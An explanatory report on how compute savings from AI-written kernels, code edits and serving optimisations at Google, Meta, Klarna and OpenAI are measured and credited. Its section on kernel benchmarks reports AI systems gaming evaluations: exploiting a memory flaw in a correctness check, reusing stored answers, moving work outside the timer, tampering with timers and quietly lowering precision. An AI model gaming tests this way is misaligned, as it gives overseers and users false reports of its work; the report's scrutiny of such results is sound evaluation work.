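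Wongpanich and colleagues describe a technique in production at Google that overlaps the exchange of data between chips with computation. It raised training throughput by up to 38% and reached 72% utilisation on a language model with 500 billion parameters, using 1,024 TPUs. At that level, better software could save at most another 28% of the time without changing the model or the chips. An automated search can save much less when training is already well tuned.

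Utilisation usually describes a job while it is running normally, so it can miss the time chips spend waiting to start or redoing work after a crash. Wongpanich and colleagues include this lost time in ML productivity goodput, which is the product of scheduling, runtime and program goodput. Program goodput by itself is close to utilisation.

Wongpanich and colleagues also explain why simpler measures mislead. Occupancy is the share of chips allocated to jobs, so it includes chips that are waiting for data. Duty cycle is the share of time a chip is active, which includes time spent on redundant calculations. An AI system could therefore improve either number without saving any compute.

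A job might hold its chips for 100 seconds, computing for 90 and waiting for 10. The computation would take 45 seconds at the chips' peak speed. A better kernel then cuts the computing time by 9 seconds and leaves the waiting time unchanged.

| | Old kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Program goodput | 45 ÷ 90 = 50% | 45 ÷ 81 = 55.6% |
| Runtime goodput | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 81 ÷ 91 = 89% |
| Product of the two | 45% | 49.5% |

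Program goodput rises by 11%, but the job gets only 10% more done per chip-second. Runtime goodput falls slightly because the 10 seconds of waiting are now a larger share of a shorter job. More waiting would widen the gap between the two percentages.

Wongpanich and colleagues write that one optimisation rarely has a significant effect on program goodput across the fleet, so even a good fleet-wide measure may miss the effect of a single kernel. They instead track a fixed set of the 150 most costly workloads, which also prevents changes in the mix of jobs from being mistaken for efficiency gains. Program goodput also tends to start low on a new chip and rise as engineers adapt their software to it, so a lab that introduced an AI-written kernel during that period could easily credit the kernel with the whole rise. Google hasn't published the effect of AlphaEvolve's kernel on utilisation or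 goodput.

### How kernel benchmarks mislead

Much of the public evidence on AI-written kernels comes from benchmarks rather than training runs. The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a software library for AI. For each task, a model has to write a kernel that produces the same output as the PyTorch code, but faster.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that wrote kernels for Nvidia chips, with claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Some of the kernels were bogus. A Twitter user who examined them noted that the system had found a way around the correctness check, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, according to the updated news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×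 Performance Gains* (2025).

Sakana's researchers later published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their new system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. The lower figure is still a substantial gain, equivalent to removing about a third of the runtime, but it is far below 100 times. Some of the kernels that exploited flaws had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

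Averaging the speed-ups makes such errors worse. Suppose a system makes no difference on 99 tasks and is wrongly credited with a 100-fold speed-up on one more. Its average speed-up is almost 2, which suggests that it has halved the total time. If all the tasks originally took equally long, the total time would have fallen by only about 1%, even if the 100-fold speed-up were real.

There are many ways to score well without doing the work:

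- *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug that let a kernel reuse memory still holding the correct answer from the reference program. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass.
- The model in *CUDA-L1* (2025) appeared to make a program 18 times faster by moving work to where the timer didn't measure it. The computation was no faster than before.
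- *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result back afterwards. Others tampered with the timer or replayed saved answers.

Kernels that don't exploit flaws in the benchmark can also have inflated scores, usually because the baseline is weak. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that the gains depended heavily on how PyTorch was configured. Its baseline switches on TF32, a number format that lets Nvidia chips multiply matrices faster at slightly lower precision. Without TF32 in the baseline, part of a model's apparent speed-up may be available to an engineer who changes one setting. Small inputs cause a different problem, which *Kevin* also describes. When the calculation takes very little time, much of the measured runtime is the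 fixed time needed to start a kernel, and a large reduction in that time is weak evidence of a speed-up on large jobs.

Benchmark results also depend on the input shapes tested. Lange and colleagues note that KernelBench tests each task on only one input configuration, so a kernel can be tailored to that configuration and slow on all others. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real use by testing six coding agents on 30 operations and 440 input shapes from the records of a production cluster at Alibaba. The best agent reached only about 10% of the speed that the hardware allows. In many of the passes, the agents had fallen back on PyTorch's own code instead of writing a new kernel.

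A kernel that is fast on realistic inputs can be slower than expected once engineers install it. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good benchmark scores routinely slow down in the software that companies use to serve models, where they must work with other code and the compiler. This is the strongest reason not to treat a kernel's benchmark result as a measure of compute saved.

These problems are well known. *D2K-Bench* (October 2026) lists thirteen kernel benchmarks, several of which use hidden tests, hardware limits or production workloads to make scores more reliable. The agents are also improving. Yang and colleagues built one that measures its own kernels, revises them and consults a library of optimisation advice. In a controlled case study, its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned production versions.

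The Gemini result avoids most of these problems because it used an expert-written baseline and real shapes, and the search couldn't alter the mathematics. Its 1% cut in training time is much stronger evidence of saved compute than a 100-fold speed-up on a benchmark.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta has published the most detailed account of AI-written kernels in production. Its system, KernelEvolve, writes kernels for the models that select which advertisements people see. These models run on Nvidia and AMD chips and Meta's own chip, MTIA. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper that Meta revised in July 2026, the system runs a propose-and-test loop much like AlphaEvolve's, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It scores each correct kernel by dividing the PyTorch version's runtime by the kernel's, and gives incorrect kernels zero.

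Meta reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. The paper also compares one kernel with two baselines, which shows how much the measured speed-up depends on the baseline. The kernel performs a one-dimensional convolution, which finds patterns in a sequence of user activity. PyTorch has a standard function for this, but engineers often reshape the data to use a faster two-dimensional function.

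| Input | Standard PyTorch | Reshaped PyTorch | KernelEvolve | Speed-up over standard | Speed-up over reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production shape, 16-bit | 0.342 ms | 0.241 ms | 0.149 ms | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| Production shape, 32-bit | 0.614 ms | 0.464 ms | 0.356 ms | 1.73× | 1.30× |
| Same layer, smaller batch, 32-bit | 0.046 ms | 0.032 ms | 0.035 ms | 1.32× | 0.93× |
| Much larger layer, 16-bit | 0.715 ms | 0.554 ms | 1.128 ms | 0.63× | 0.49× |

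On the production shape with 16-bit numbers, the kernel cuts running time by 57% in one comparison and 38% in the other. The second figure is the better estimate of the saving if Meta's engineers would otherwise have used the reshaping trick. On the much larger layer, which the search did not target, the kernel takes twice as long as the reshaped version. This needn't slow Meta down, because the system uses the standard libraries whenever its own kernel is slower.

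The gain also depends on how much work engineers have already put into a chip's software. Compared with the reshaped version, the same kind of kernel was 1.62 times as fast on Nvidia's H100, 1.06 times as fast on AMD's MI350 and 4.71 times as fast on Meta's own chip, MTIA. Meta attributes the large gain on MTIA to less mature software libraries. The 17-times result also comes from MTIA. KernelEvolve could barely improve on PyTorch for very simple operations, such as division.

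Timing too small a part of a computation can also hide a saving and lead an engineer to reject the faster version. In a profile of the convolution on an Nvidia chip, KernelEvolve's main step took about twice as long as PyTorch's. KernelEvolve's version was still faster overall because it avoided rearranging the data in memory before and after that step.

Some kernels save compute because the work might otherwise have to run on other hardware. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if even one has no kernel for the AI chip, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. That adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay and the cost of the servers. If Meta writes the missing kernel, the kernel's speed-up figure won't include the delay or server cost it avoids.

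Meta's engineering blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports whole-model throughput gains of over 60% for inference with the Andromeda advertising model on Nvidia chips, and over 25% for training another advertising model on MTIA. If the rest of the work stays the same, machine time falls by at least 37% per request and at least 20% per training run. Both reductions are far larger than the 1% for Gemini, and they are more useful than kernel speed-ups because they cover the whole model. Calculating Meta's overall saving would also require knowing how much of its fleet runs each model, and Meta has more than 1,500 distinct ranking models.

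### Klarna's doubled training speed

The payments company Klarna has reported a larger gain. Novikov and colleagues write in their May 2026 progress report that Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. At face value, this halves the training time, a percentage saving fifty times as large as Google's.

By Amdahl's law, the parts that AlphaEvolve changed must have taken up at least half of Klarna's training time. Either the search changed much more than one kernel, or the original code had a large bottleneck somewhere. The improvement in quality suggests that the search may also have changed the model or the training method, in which case the old and new runs don't do the same work. The report doesn't describe the baseline, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

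A doubling in training speed may well reflect the inefficiency of the old code more than the ability of the AI system. Suppose a search doubles one company's training speed by raising utilisation from 20% to 40%, while another company gains 1% by going from 60% to 60.6%. The first company still needs about 50% more compute than the second to train the same model on the same chips. Google's engineers had worked on Gemini's kernels for years, so a 1% gain there may have been harder to find than a doubling elsewhere.

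A baseline can be checked by testing how much a simple adjustment would improve it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for route-planning software in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* Their coding agents, including one that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, improved on an expert-written solver, but by no more than a simple change to one of the solver's parameters could have done. For the Gemini kernel, the equivalent check would be to autotune the tile size separately for each shape. Novikov and colleagues don't report this check, so it isn't known how much of the 23% Google could have achieved with ordinary autotuning, which would have to be rerun for every new shape.

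## Savings reported from production code and model serving

Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel is a small program that accounts for a measurable share of a very compute-intensive job, but most of the software in a large fleet consists of millions of functions that each use a tiny part of the processor time. Google and Meta have both built AI systems that improve such code a few lines at a time, and the savings they report are sums over many small edits. The accuracy of these sums depends on how well engineers can measure the processor time one function uses, and on how they attribute reductions to individual edits.

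### What one function costs

The usual instrument is a continuous profiler. It interrupts running machines at random moments and records which function the processor is executing and the chain of functions that called it. If a function appears in 5,000 of a million samples, it uses about 0.5% of processor time, with a random error of about 0.007 percentage points.

An engineer can then calculate what an edit saved:

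saving = (processor time per request before − processor time per request after) × number of requests

Measuring time per request keeps a fall in traffic from counting as a saving.

Engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, noticed that the compiler had added two unnecessary safety checks to every pass of a loop in one function. They removed the checks and made a few other changes, and the function became 25% faster. CPU use in the services that relied on it fell by 0.75%, so the function must have taken up 3–4% of their CPU time. Datadog expected to save tens of thousands of dollars a year.

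The cost of many functions is harder to assign because different parts of the code call them. A helper that copies text might have thousands of callers, and the waste is usually in a caller that copies text needlessly. Google's profiling therefore adds the cost of widely shared functions to the functions that call them.

Adding up savings edit by edit can also count the same processor time twice. Suppose a function uses 1,000 cores across the fleet. One edit makes it twice as fast, and another makes the rest of the code call it half as often. Either edit alone would save 500 cores, but together they save 750, because the second can only halve what the first one left. The total is right if engineers measure each edit against the code as it was just before that edit, and too high if they measure both against the original. Even a correct total goes out of date as programmers rewrite or delete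 the edited functions.

### Google's ECO

*ECO* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a system that searches the company's code for known kinds of waste. Google's engineers collected more than 55,000 past edits that had improved performance and sorted them into a dictionary of "anti-patterns", or wasteful coding habits. Examples include copying a large table when the program only needs to read it, looking up the same entry twice, and letting a list grow item by item without reserving memory for it, so that the program has to keep moving the whole list to a larger space in memory.

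ECO uses profiler data to select pieces of code that use between 0.1% and 25% of a program's processor time, because smaller pieces aren't worth an engineer's attention and larger ones tend to be high-level structure with no single fault to correct. It converts each of the more than 10 million remaining candidates into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar code gets similar numbers, and retrieves the functions that most resemble past examples of an anti-pattern.

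A language model trained on Google's past improvements then writes an edit, which must pass the existing tests, a review by the model, and a review by the code's owners. Once the edit is live, engineers use the profiler to measure its effect and watch for regressions, which are changes that make software slower or increase the resources it uses.

The 2025 paper gives full results for three anti-patterns. It measures savings in normalised cores, which lets engineers add them up across old and new hardware. One normalised core is the number of instructions per second that one core delivers on a reference machine.

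| Waste removed | Edits generated | Failed automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Kept in production | Normalised cores saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary copies | 4,959 | 16% | 36% | 47% | 331,000 |
| Repeated lookups | 1,421 | 37% | 47% | 15% | 125,000 |
| Lists without reserved memory | 4,035 | 20% | 23% | 57% | 618,000 |

About 46% of the edits generated across the three patterns reached production and stayed there. Google rolled back fewer than 0.5% of the edits it submitted. Human reviewers did much to keep that rate low by rejecting about 41% of the edits they received, all of which had passed every automatic check. ECO found the opportunities and wrote the code, but people still read about 8,000 edits for these three patterns alone.

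The number of accepted edits is a poor measure of the compute they save. Edits that fixed repeated lookups were the least common, but each saved about 570 normalised cores on average, compared with about 140 for an edit that removed an unnecessary copy.

A low rollback rate also does not show that the edits made the code faster, because an edit that changes nothing important is very unlikely to cause a rollback. Google's engineers point out that most tests give no indication of performance. In one of their small experiments, a human expert made the code 3.59 times as fast by fixing an unnecessary copy. The engineers then took five samples from the model, using a prompt that asked it to alternate between reasoning and acting. The best was 5.9 times as fast as the original, the median was barely faster, and the worst was about twenty times slower.

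Google usually can't try several versions of an edit in production to see which is fastest. In the experiments, its engineers found that picking the version that changed the code least was a good strategy. It avoided the worst results, though it also gave up some of the largest gains. After release, they use the profiler to measure each edit's effect, so ECO's total is better evidence than a sum of predicted speed-ups would be.

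The reported total differs between two versions of the paper. The 2025 version put the savings from 6,400 edits at over 2 million normalised cores in a year, or over 500,000 per quarter. A revised version, which Lin, Maas and colleagues presented at an operating systems conference in July 2026, again reports just over 6,400 edits but puts the savings at "several hundred thousand normalized CPU cores".

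The earlier total may be higher because it counted the same savings more than once. If a set of edits saves 500,000 cores all year, adding four quarterly readings gives 2 million, although Google never has more than 500,000 extra cores at once. Lin and colleagues may also have adopted a stricter measure. Either way, "several hundred thousand" is the safer number to quote.

Converting the saving into a share of Google's compute requires the size of its fleet in normalised cores. If the fleet had 100 million, a saving of 500,000 would be 0.5%, compared with 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, and a saving of 2 million would be 2%.

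Google already used some of the obvious alternatives to ECO. Its compilers optimise code automatically, and a tool called Clang-Tidy finds simple cases of some of the same anti-patterns. For example, Clang-Tidy can suggest reserving memory for a list when a loop contains a single statement, but it misses more complicated loops. Google's engineers judged that writing rules by hand for every such case would soon take more work than the savings justified. The savings therefore come mostly from improvements that Google's existing tools would have missed, although an engineer who happened to read the same function might have spotted some.

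### Meta's recovered megawatts

Meta measures its savings in electrical power. In an April 2026 engineering post, it reports that its Capacity Efficiency programme has recovered "hundreds of megawatts" (Meta, 2026). For comparison, OpenAI's entire compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so even 200 megawatts would be about a tenth of that.

AI's share of this saving is much less clear, because the post doesn't separate out the megawatts that engineers recovered without AI. The post opens by describing AI agents that find and fix performance problems, "recovering hundreds of megawatts (MW) of power", but its closing section attributes the same amount to the whole programme and describes the AI systems as contributing. The closing description is probably more accurate, because the programme had older tools that worked well for years before it added the agents.

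The programme has two halves, which Meta calls offence and defence. On offence, engineers pick a possible improvement from a list, such as storing a function's results to avoid recalculating them, and an AI agent writes the code. The agent looks up the relevant functions, documentation and earlier examples, checks its work, and places the result in the engineer's editor. This process is similar to ECO.

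Defence deals with regressions. A tool called FBDetect catches thousands of them a week, some as small as 0.005%. A change that small would be almost invisible in a service's total CPU use. Detecting it by comparing two groups of tasks would take about 300 million tasks in each group, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for the scheduling rule and assuming the 22% spread between tasks that Google's engineers measured in their own cells.

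Small regressions are easier to detect when each function is measured separately. If a function uses 0.05% of a service's CPU time, a regression that adds 0.005% to the service's total raises that function's CPU time by 10%. About 3 million profiler samples before the change and 3 million after would be enough to detect the rise.

FBDetect then tries to identify the change responsible, mostly by traditional methods such as comparing the affected functions with recent edits. A newer component, the AI Regression Solver, writes a fix and sends it to the author of the original change for review. Meta says AI can cut about ten hours of manual investigation to about 30 minutes.

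The energy saved by faster diagnosis depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a regression wastes 1 megawatt. If an engineer would have fixed it anyway, finding the cause nine and a half hours sooner saves 9.5 megawatt-hours. If Meta would have left it in place, the fix saves 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, over 900 times as much. According to Meta, engineers traditionally either rolled back a change that caused a regression or ignored it, so the solver's saving depends heavily on how many of its fixes are for regressions that engineers would have ignored.

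Defence savings also just keep a fleet from becoming less efficient. A company could recover 50 megawatts a year by fixing regressions while its services used as much power per request as the year before. It is reasonable to add those 50 megawatts to the savings from offence when judging the programme's value, but not when judging how much the software has improved.

Some fixes also reduce the amount of work a service does. In one of Meta's examples, an agent can mitigate regressions caused by logging by increasing sampling, which presumably means that the service records only some events. That may be sensible, but the service no longer does the same work, so a strict comparison would exclude the saving.

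### Storage savings at Google

AlphaEvolve's newer infrastructure results use measures that relate less directly to compute. Novikov and colleagues report that better compaction rules cut Spanner's write amplification by 20%. A database like Spanner writes new data to small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, which is called compaction. Each merge writes the same data to storage again, so storing 1 GB might eventually take 10 GB of writes, which a 20% cut would reduce to 8 GB.

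A database can also reduce its writes by merging less often, but then it may have to search more files to find an entry, and outdated copies take up space for longer. An estimate of the compute saved would have to subtract any extra compute used for reading.

Estimating the fleet-wide saving also requires Spanner's share of Google's capacity. If Spanner used 5% of that capacity and these writes accounted for a tenth of Spanner's use, cutting them by 20% would save 0.1% of fleet capacity. If the storage drives had capacity to spare, the immediate saving would be smaller, and the main benefit might be longer drive life.

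The reduction of nearly 9% in software's storage footprint is even harder to convert into a compute saving, because a smaller program doesn't necessarily run fewer instructions. Compilers often make a program larger to make it faster, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it. Reversing that choice would save storage but use more processor time. Novikov and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with insights for new compiler strategies, so engineers may have done much of the work of turning those insights into a saving.

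They also report that AlphaEvolve took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache. This saved engineers' time, but they give no figure for the compute the new rules save.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol cut OpenAI's serving costs

Serving a language model is a more concentrated expense than running a company's general software, and a lab can measure it per token. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's kernel work had cut serving costs by 20%. Kernel work was one of four areas in which the model helped.

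Sol worked on load balancing, the way requests are spread across chips. It analysed production traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked, and tested new routing rules. For example, if uneven routing pushes the busiest of ten groups of chips to its limit while others have room, the ten groups might average 60% of capacity. If better routing raised the average to 75%, eight groups could serve the same traffic, a saving of 20%. OpenAI says that the improvements "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no number.

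Sol also worked on the calculation that produces each token. It looked for steps that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and it rewrote production kernels. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages that the company maintains. The 20% reduction in serving cost comes from Sol's work on this calculation. If kernels accounted for 80% of the cost of serving, their cost would have had to fall by 25% to achieve that reduction.

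The third area was the small draft model that guesses tokens ahead of the large one. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

If each guess is equally likely to be right, raising the acceptance rate from 70% to 78% with four guesses increases the output from about 2.8 tokens per pass to 3.2, a gain of 17%. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure and supervised its training, including when hardware failed. OpenAI's gain was more than 15%. The compute saved will be a little less than the formula gives, because the large model also processes the guesses it rejects, and because the draft model and the experiments use compute too.

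Finally, Sol helped tune the serving software's settings, such as how many requests to process together, separately for different kinds of workload. Engineers had relied on broad rules because there were too many combinations to tune systematically. OpenAI gives no figure for this saving either, so the combined saving from all four areas may be considerably more than 20%.

OpenAI's posts give the saving as 20%, but some retellings say "up to 20%", which would make it the best result among several models or workloads. In the first post, OpenAI describes a cut in "end-to-end serving costs", which could mean the whole GPT-5.6 family. In the second, published a day later, it refers to the cost of "serving the model", apparently Sol alone. If Sol accounted for half of OpenAI's serving costs and the other models gained nothing, the total saving would be 10%.

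OpenAI describes its checks only in general terms. It uses a tool called FpSan to help verify that the kernels calculate correctly, and it measures how the whole system behaves in production. It doesn't give the baseline date, the measurement period or an error range, and it doesn't mention keeping some traffic on the old kernels for comparison. A 20% change is much easier to distinguish from noise than a 0.7% change, but over several weeks a shift in the mix of requests can easily change the cost per token by a few per cent.

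The two posts also differ on how much people did. The first says that Sol rewrote the kernels autonomously. The second repeats this but places it "within a human-led process", and says that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost, which allows for other causes. Engineers evidently chose the targets, built the checking tools and decided what to deploy, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent or how often they corrected the model.

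Even an exact figure for cost per token would miss part of the saving, because

cost of a task = tokens used × cost per token

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. If a task that took 10,000 tokens now takes 7,000, and each token costs 20% less, the task costs 44% less. Only part of that reduction comes from Sol's engineering, and the rest comes from how people trained the model.

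The software that connects the model to its tools can matter even more. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If a task takes 30 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 930,000 input tokens in total. OpenAI's software adds new material only at the end of the history, so the system can reuse its calculations for everything that came before. With perfect reuse, it would process only 60,000 tokens from scratch. OpenAI presents this as a design choice and doesn't credit it to Sol.

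### The June report of halved costs

The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported a larger gain a month before OpenAI's posts. According to one person who knew about the discussions, OpenAI engineers had told colleagues in June that they could more than halve the cost of running existing models. They had applied the new techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred GPUs to serve them.

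The result was probably less dramatic than the number of GPUs suggests. OpenAI limits what visitors without an account can do, so they use relatively little compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* adds that nobody outside the company knows how many GPUs the service needed before, or whether the gain would carry over to the full product. If the number fell from 500 to 200, for example, OpenAI saved 300 GPUs. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would power 950,000 GPUs, so the saving would be about 0.03% of its fleet. The number needed also varies with traffic, and "at one point" could refer to a quiet hour.

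The Information could only list possible methods. Some, such as reusing earlier calculations or processing more requests together, produce the same answers with less compute. Others might change the answers. Quantisation stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can make its answers slightly worse, and routing sends easy questions to a smaller model. A halving achieved with those methods would come partly from changing the product.

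The report credits engineers and doesn't mention an AI system. The engineers may have used one, as OpenAI's staff were already using Codex, the company's coding agent, to tune its serving software. The June techniques may also overlap with the improvements that OpenAI credited to Sol in July. Until OpenAI says more, it would be wrong to combine the two savings into a 60% fall in costs, or to count the June result as a saving found by AI.

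### Speed, price and compute per token

*How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), published on Nvidia's blog on 1 October, reports that the model's Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 8 times faster than its Standard mode. The post credits optimisations made through OpenAI's own models, and quotes OpenAI's chief technology officer of compute saying the company "used our internal models to optimize inference on NVIDIA GPUs".

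A lab can serve a model eight times faster while using more compute per token. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from its memory. One read can serve every request in the same batch, so large batches use less compute per token, but each user waits longer for the next token. A lab can shorten that wait by making batches smaller and splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip has less to read.

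The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the quantities can move separately.

| Configuration | Chips | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Chip-seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 100 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Standard with better kernels | 8 | 125 | 50 | 1.28 |
| Fast | 32 | 20 | 400 | 4 |

The better kernels save 20% of the compute but do not make answers faster for users. The fast configuration is eight times as fast for each user and uses two and a half times as much compute per token.

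Harris's comparison is also between two modes that OpenAI sells side by side, rather than between the software before and after the AI-made changes, so part of the eightfold gain probably comes from a different configuration. The AI-written kernels may well have made the faster mode practical, but Harris doesn't separate their effect. Nvidia has a commercial interest in showing how fast its chips can run.

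Speed can also come from different hardware. In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could run at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times faster than Standard, and attributed the speed to chips made by Cerebras.

Better software can also make a model faster without saving compute. The website gentic.news reported in April 2026 that AI-optimised load balancing had made GPT-5.5 generate tokens more than 20% faster. If the tokens arrived sooner because requests no longer queued behind one another, the chips may have done as many calculations as before. OpenAI would save compute only if it used the improvement to serve the same traffic with fewer chips.

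Prices don't measure the compute per token either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same model at half the Standard price through its Batch and Flex options, and at double in Fast mode. Part of the difference reflects real costs. For example, work that can wait fills chips that would otherwise be idle. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives larger discounts to background requests that can wait eight hours than to requests that need an answer within two hours.

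Other differences are commercial. According to the same price list, the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. The price of a million output tokens will then rise from $120 to $240, and it is very unlikely that the compute needed to produce them will double at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra but not Sol, although Sol was apparently the model whose serving cost had fallen by 20%.

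PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. Compute costs per dollar of revenue therefore fell from 48 cents to 30 cents, or by 37.5%. Cheaper serving would produce that change, but so would higher prices or subscribers using the service less for the same monthly fee.

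## Which system gets the credit

To credit an AI system with a saving, we need to know whether the change saves compute, whether the AI system found it, and whether the lab would have made the saving anyway. Most of the figures that Google, Meta and OpenAI publish are evidence only that a change saves compute. The companies usually add that an AI system found the change, but they are vaguer about how much people helped and rarely say what would have happened without the system.

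That last comparison is called the counterfactual:

credit = saving with the AI system − saving the lab would have made without it

If an AI system's rule recovers 0.7% of a fleet's compute, and engineers would otherwise have written one that recovers 0.5%, the system should get credit for 0.2%. If engineers would have found an equally good rule six months later, it should get credit for the full 0.7% during those six months and nothing after that.

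### What Google would have done without AlphaEvolve

Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to produce the scheduling rule. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because its rule performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour, which matters a great deal in software that places jobs across the whole company.

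The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't report how much capacity the neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning would have recovered. It would probably have recovered some, since there would be little reason to consider a method that couldn't beat the existing rule. If it would have recovered 0.5%, AlphaEvolve added only 0.2% of the 0.7% total. But if Google would never have trusted its fleet to a neural network that engineers couldn't read, that alternative would have saved nothing in practice. An estimate of what language models add should subtract the neural network's share, but an estimate of how much AI in general saves Google should not, because deep reinforcement learning is also a kind of AI.

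AlphaEvolve's work on chip design is a clearer case. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language called Verilog, and software called synthesis tools simplifies the description as it turns it into logic gates. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit that Google's TPUs use to multiply matrices. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

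Novikov and colleagues add that synthesis tools had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip may therefore be no smaller and use no less power than it would have without AlphaEvolve. They argue that making such improvements early in the design process is still valuable. Without their remark about the synthesis tools, a reader would naturally have credited AlphaEvolve with the whole improvement.

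In a progress report a year later, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Standard tools may be less likely to find a counterintuitive design, but the report doesn't mention whether anyone checked.

AlphaEvolve's share of the credit for the Gemini kernel depends on how long engineers would have taken to match it. The estimate is several months in the white paper but weeks in Google DeepMind's announcement. Suppose the kernel stays in use for a year. If engineers would have matched it after three months, AlphaEvolve should be credited with about a quarter of the year's saving. If they would have needed three weeks, its share is about 6%. If they were too busy to try, it should be credited with the whole saving.

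### A second scheduler on the same machines

At about the same time, Google gave Borg another way to waste less capacity. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler for virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, often several to one physical machine. Its machine-learning model predicts how much longer each virtual machine will run and updates the prediction as time passes.

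The version in production, called NILAS, tries to put a new virtual machine on a physical machine where another will last at least as long, so that the newcomer doesn't delay the moment when the physical machine becomes empty. Google can then use the empty machine for a large job, move it to another pool or switch it to a low-power mode. (A pool is a group of machines reserved for one type of virtual machine.)

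NILAS raised the share of empty machines by 4 percentage points across the fleet for one family of virtual machines. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that each point is typically worth about 1% of a cluster's capacity. If that family ran on a tenth of Google's machines, the gain would be about 0.4% of the fleet, more than half of what AlphaEvolve's rule recovers.

AlphaEvolve's rule and NILAS are both meant to use idle capacity, so some of their gains may overlap. Borg compares machines on one criterion at a time and moves to the next only to break ties. For virtual machines, the packing score is among the last criteria, and NILAS comes just before it. If AlphaEvolve's rule provides that packing score, it can choose only among machines that NILAS rates equally. Alternatively, the two may mostly handle different jobs. Neither paper reports how much they overlap.

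Worah and Maas write that NILAS has run in production since early 2024. AlphaEvolve's rule was running by spring 2024 at the latest. If Google measured the 0.7% by comparing stranded capacity before and after the rule's rollout, some of the improvement could have come from NILAS.

Ling and colleagues do publish the kind of comparison that is missing for AlphaEvolve. They simulated several schedulers on records from 24 pools and measured how much each raised the share of empty machines over the existing scheduler:

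| Scheduler | Increase in empty machines |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method based on predicted lifetimes | 5.0 points |
| NILAS | 6.1 points |
| LAVA, a more thorough redesign | 6.5 points |

LAVA deserves credit for 6.5 points if Google would otherwise have kept its existing scheduler, 1.5 if it would have adopted the earlier method, and 0.4 if it already had NILAS.

### Why savings do not add up

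Even independent savings combine to less than their sum. Two 10% cuts together save 19%, because the second applies only to what the first leaves. The difference hardly matters for small percentages. Savings of 0.7% and 0.6%, for example, combine to almost exactly 1.3%.

Overlap between improvements can matter much more. Spotify's *cumulative holdback evaluation*, a guide to measuring many product changes together, notes that the combined effect of ten experiments with a 1% improvement each can be much smaller or larger than 10%.

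Suppose system A recovers 0.7% of a fleet on its own, system B recovers 0.6% on its own, and the two together recover 1.0%. The lab might divide the credit by order of arrival, giving each system whatever it added when it was installed:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| B first, then A | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Average of the two orders | 0.55% | 0.45% | 1.0% |

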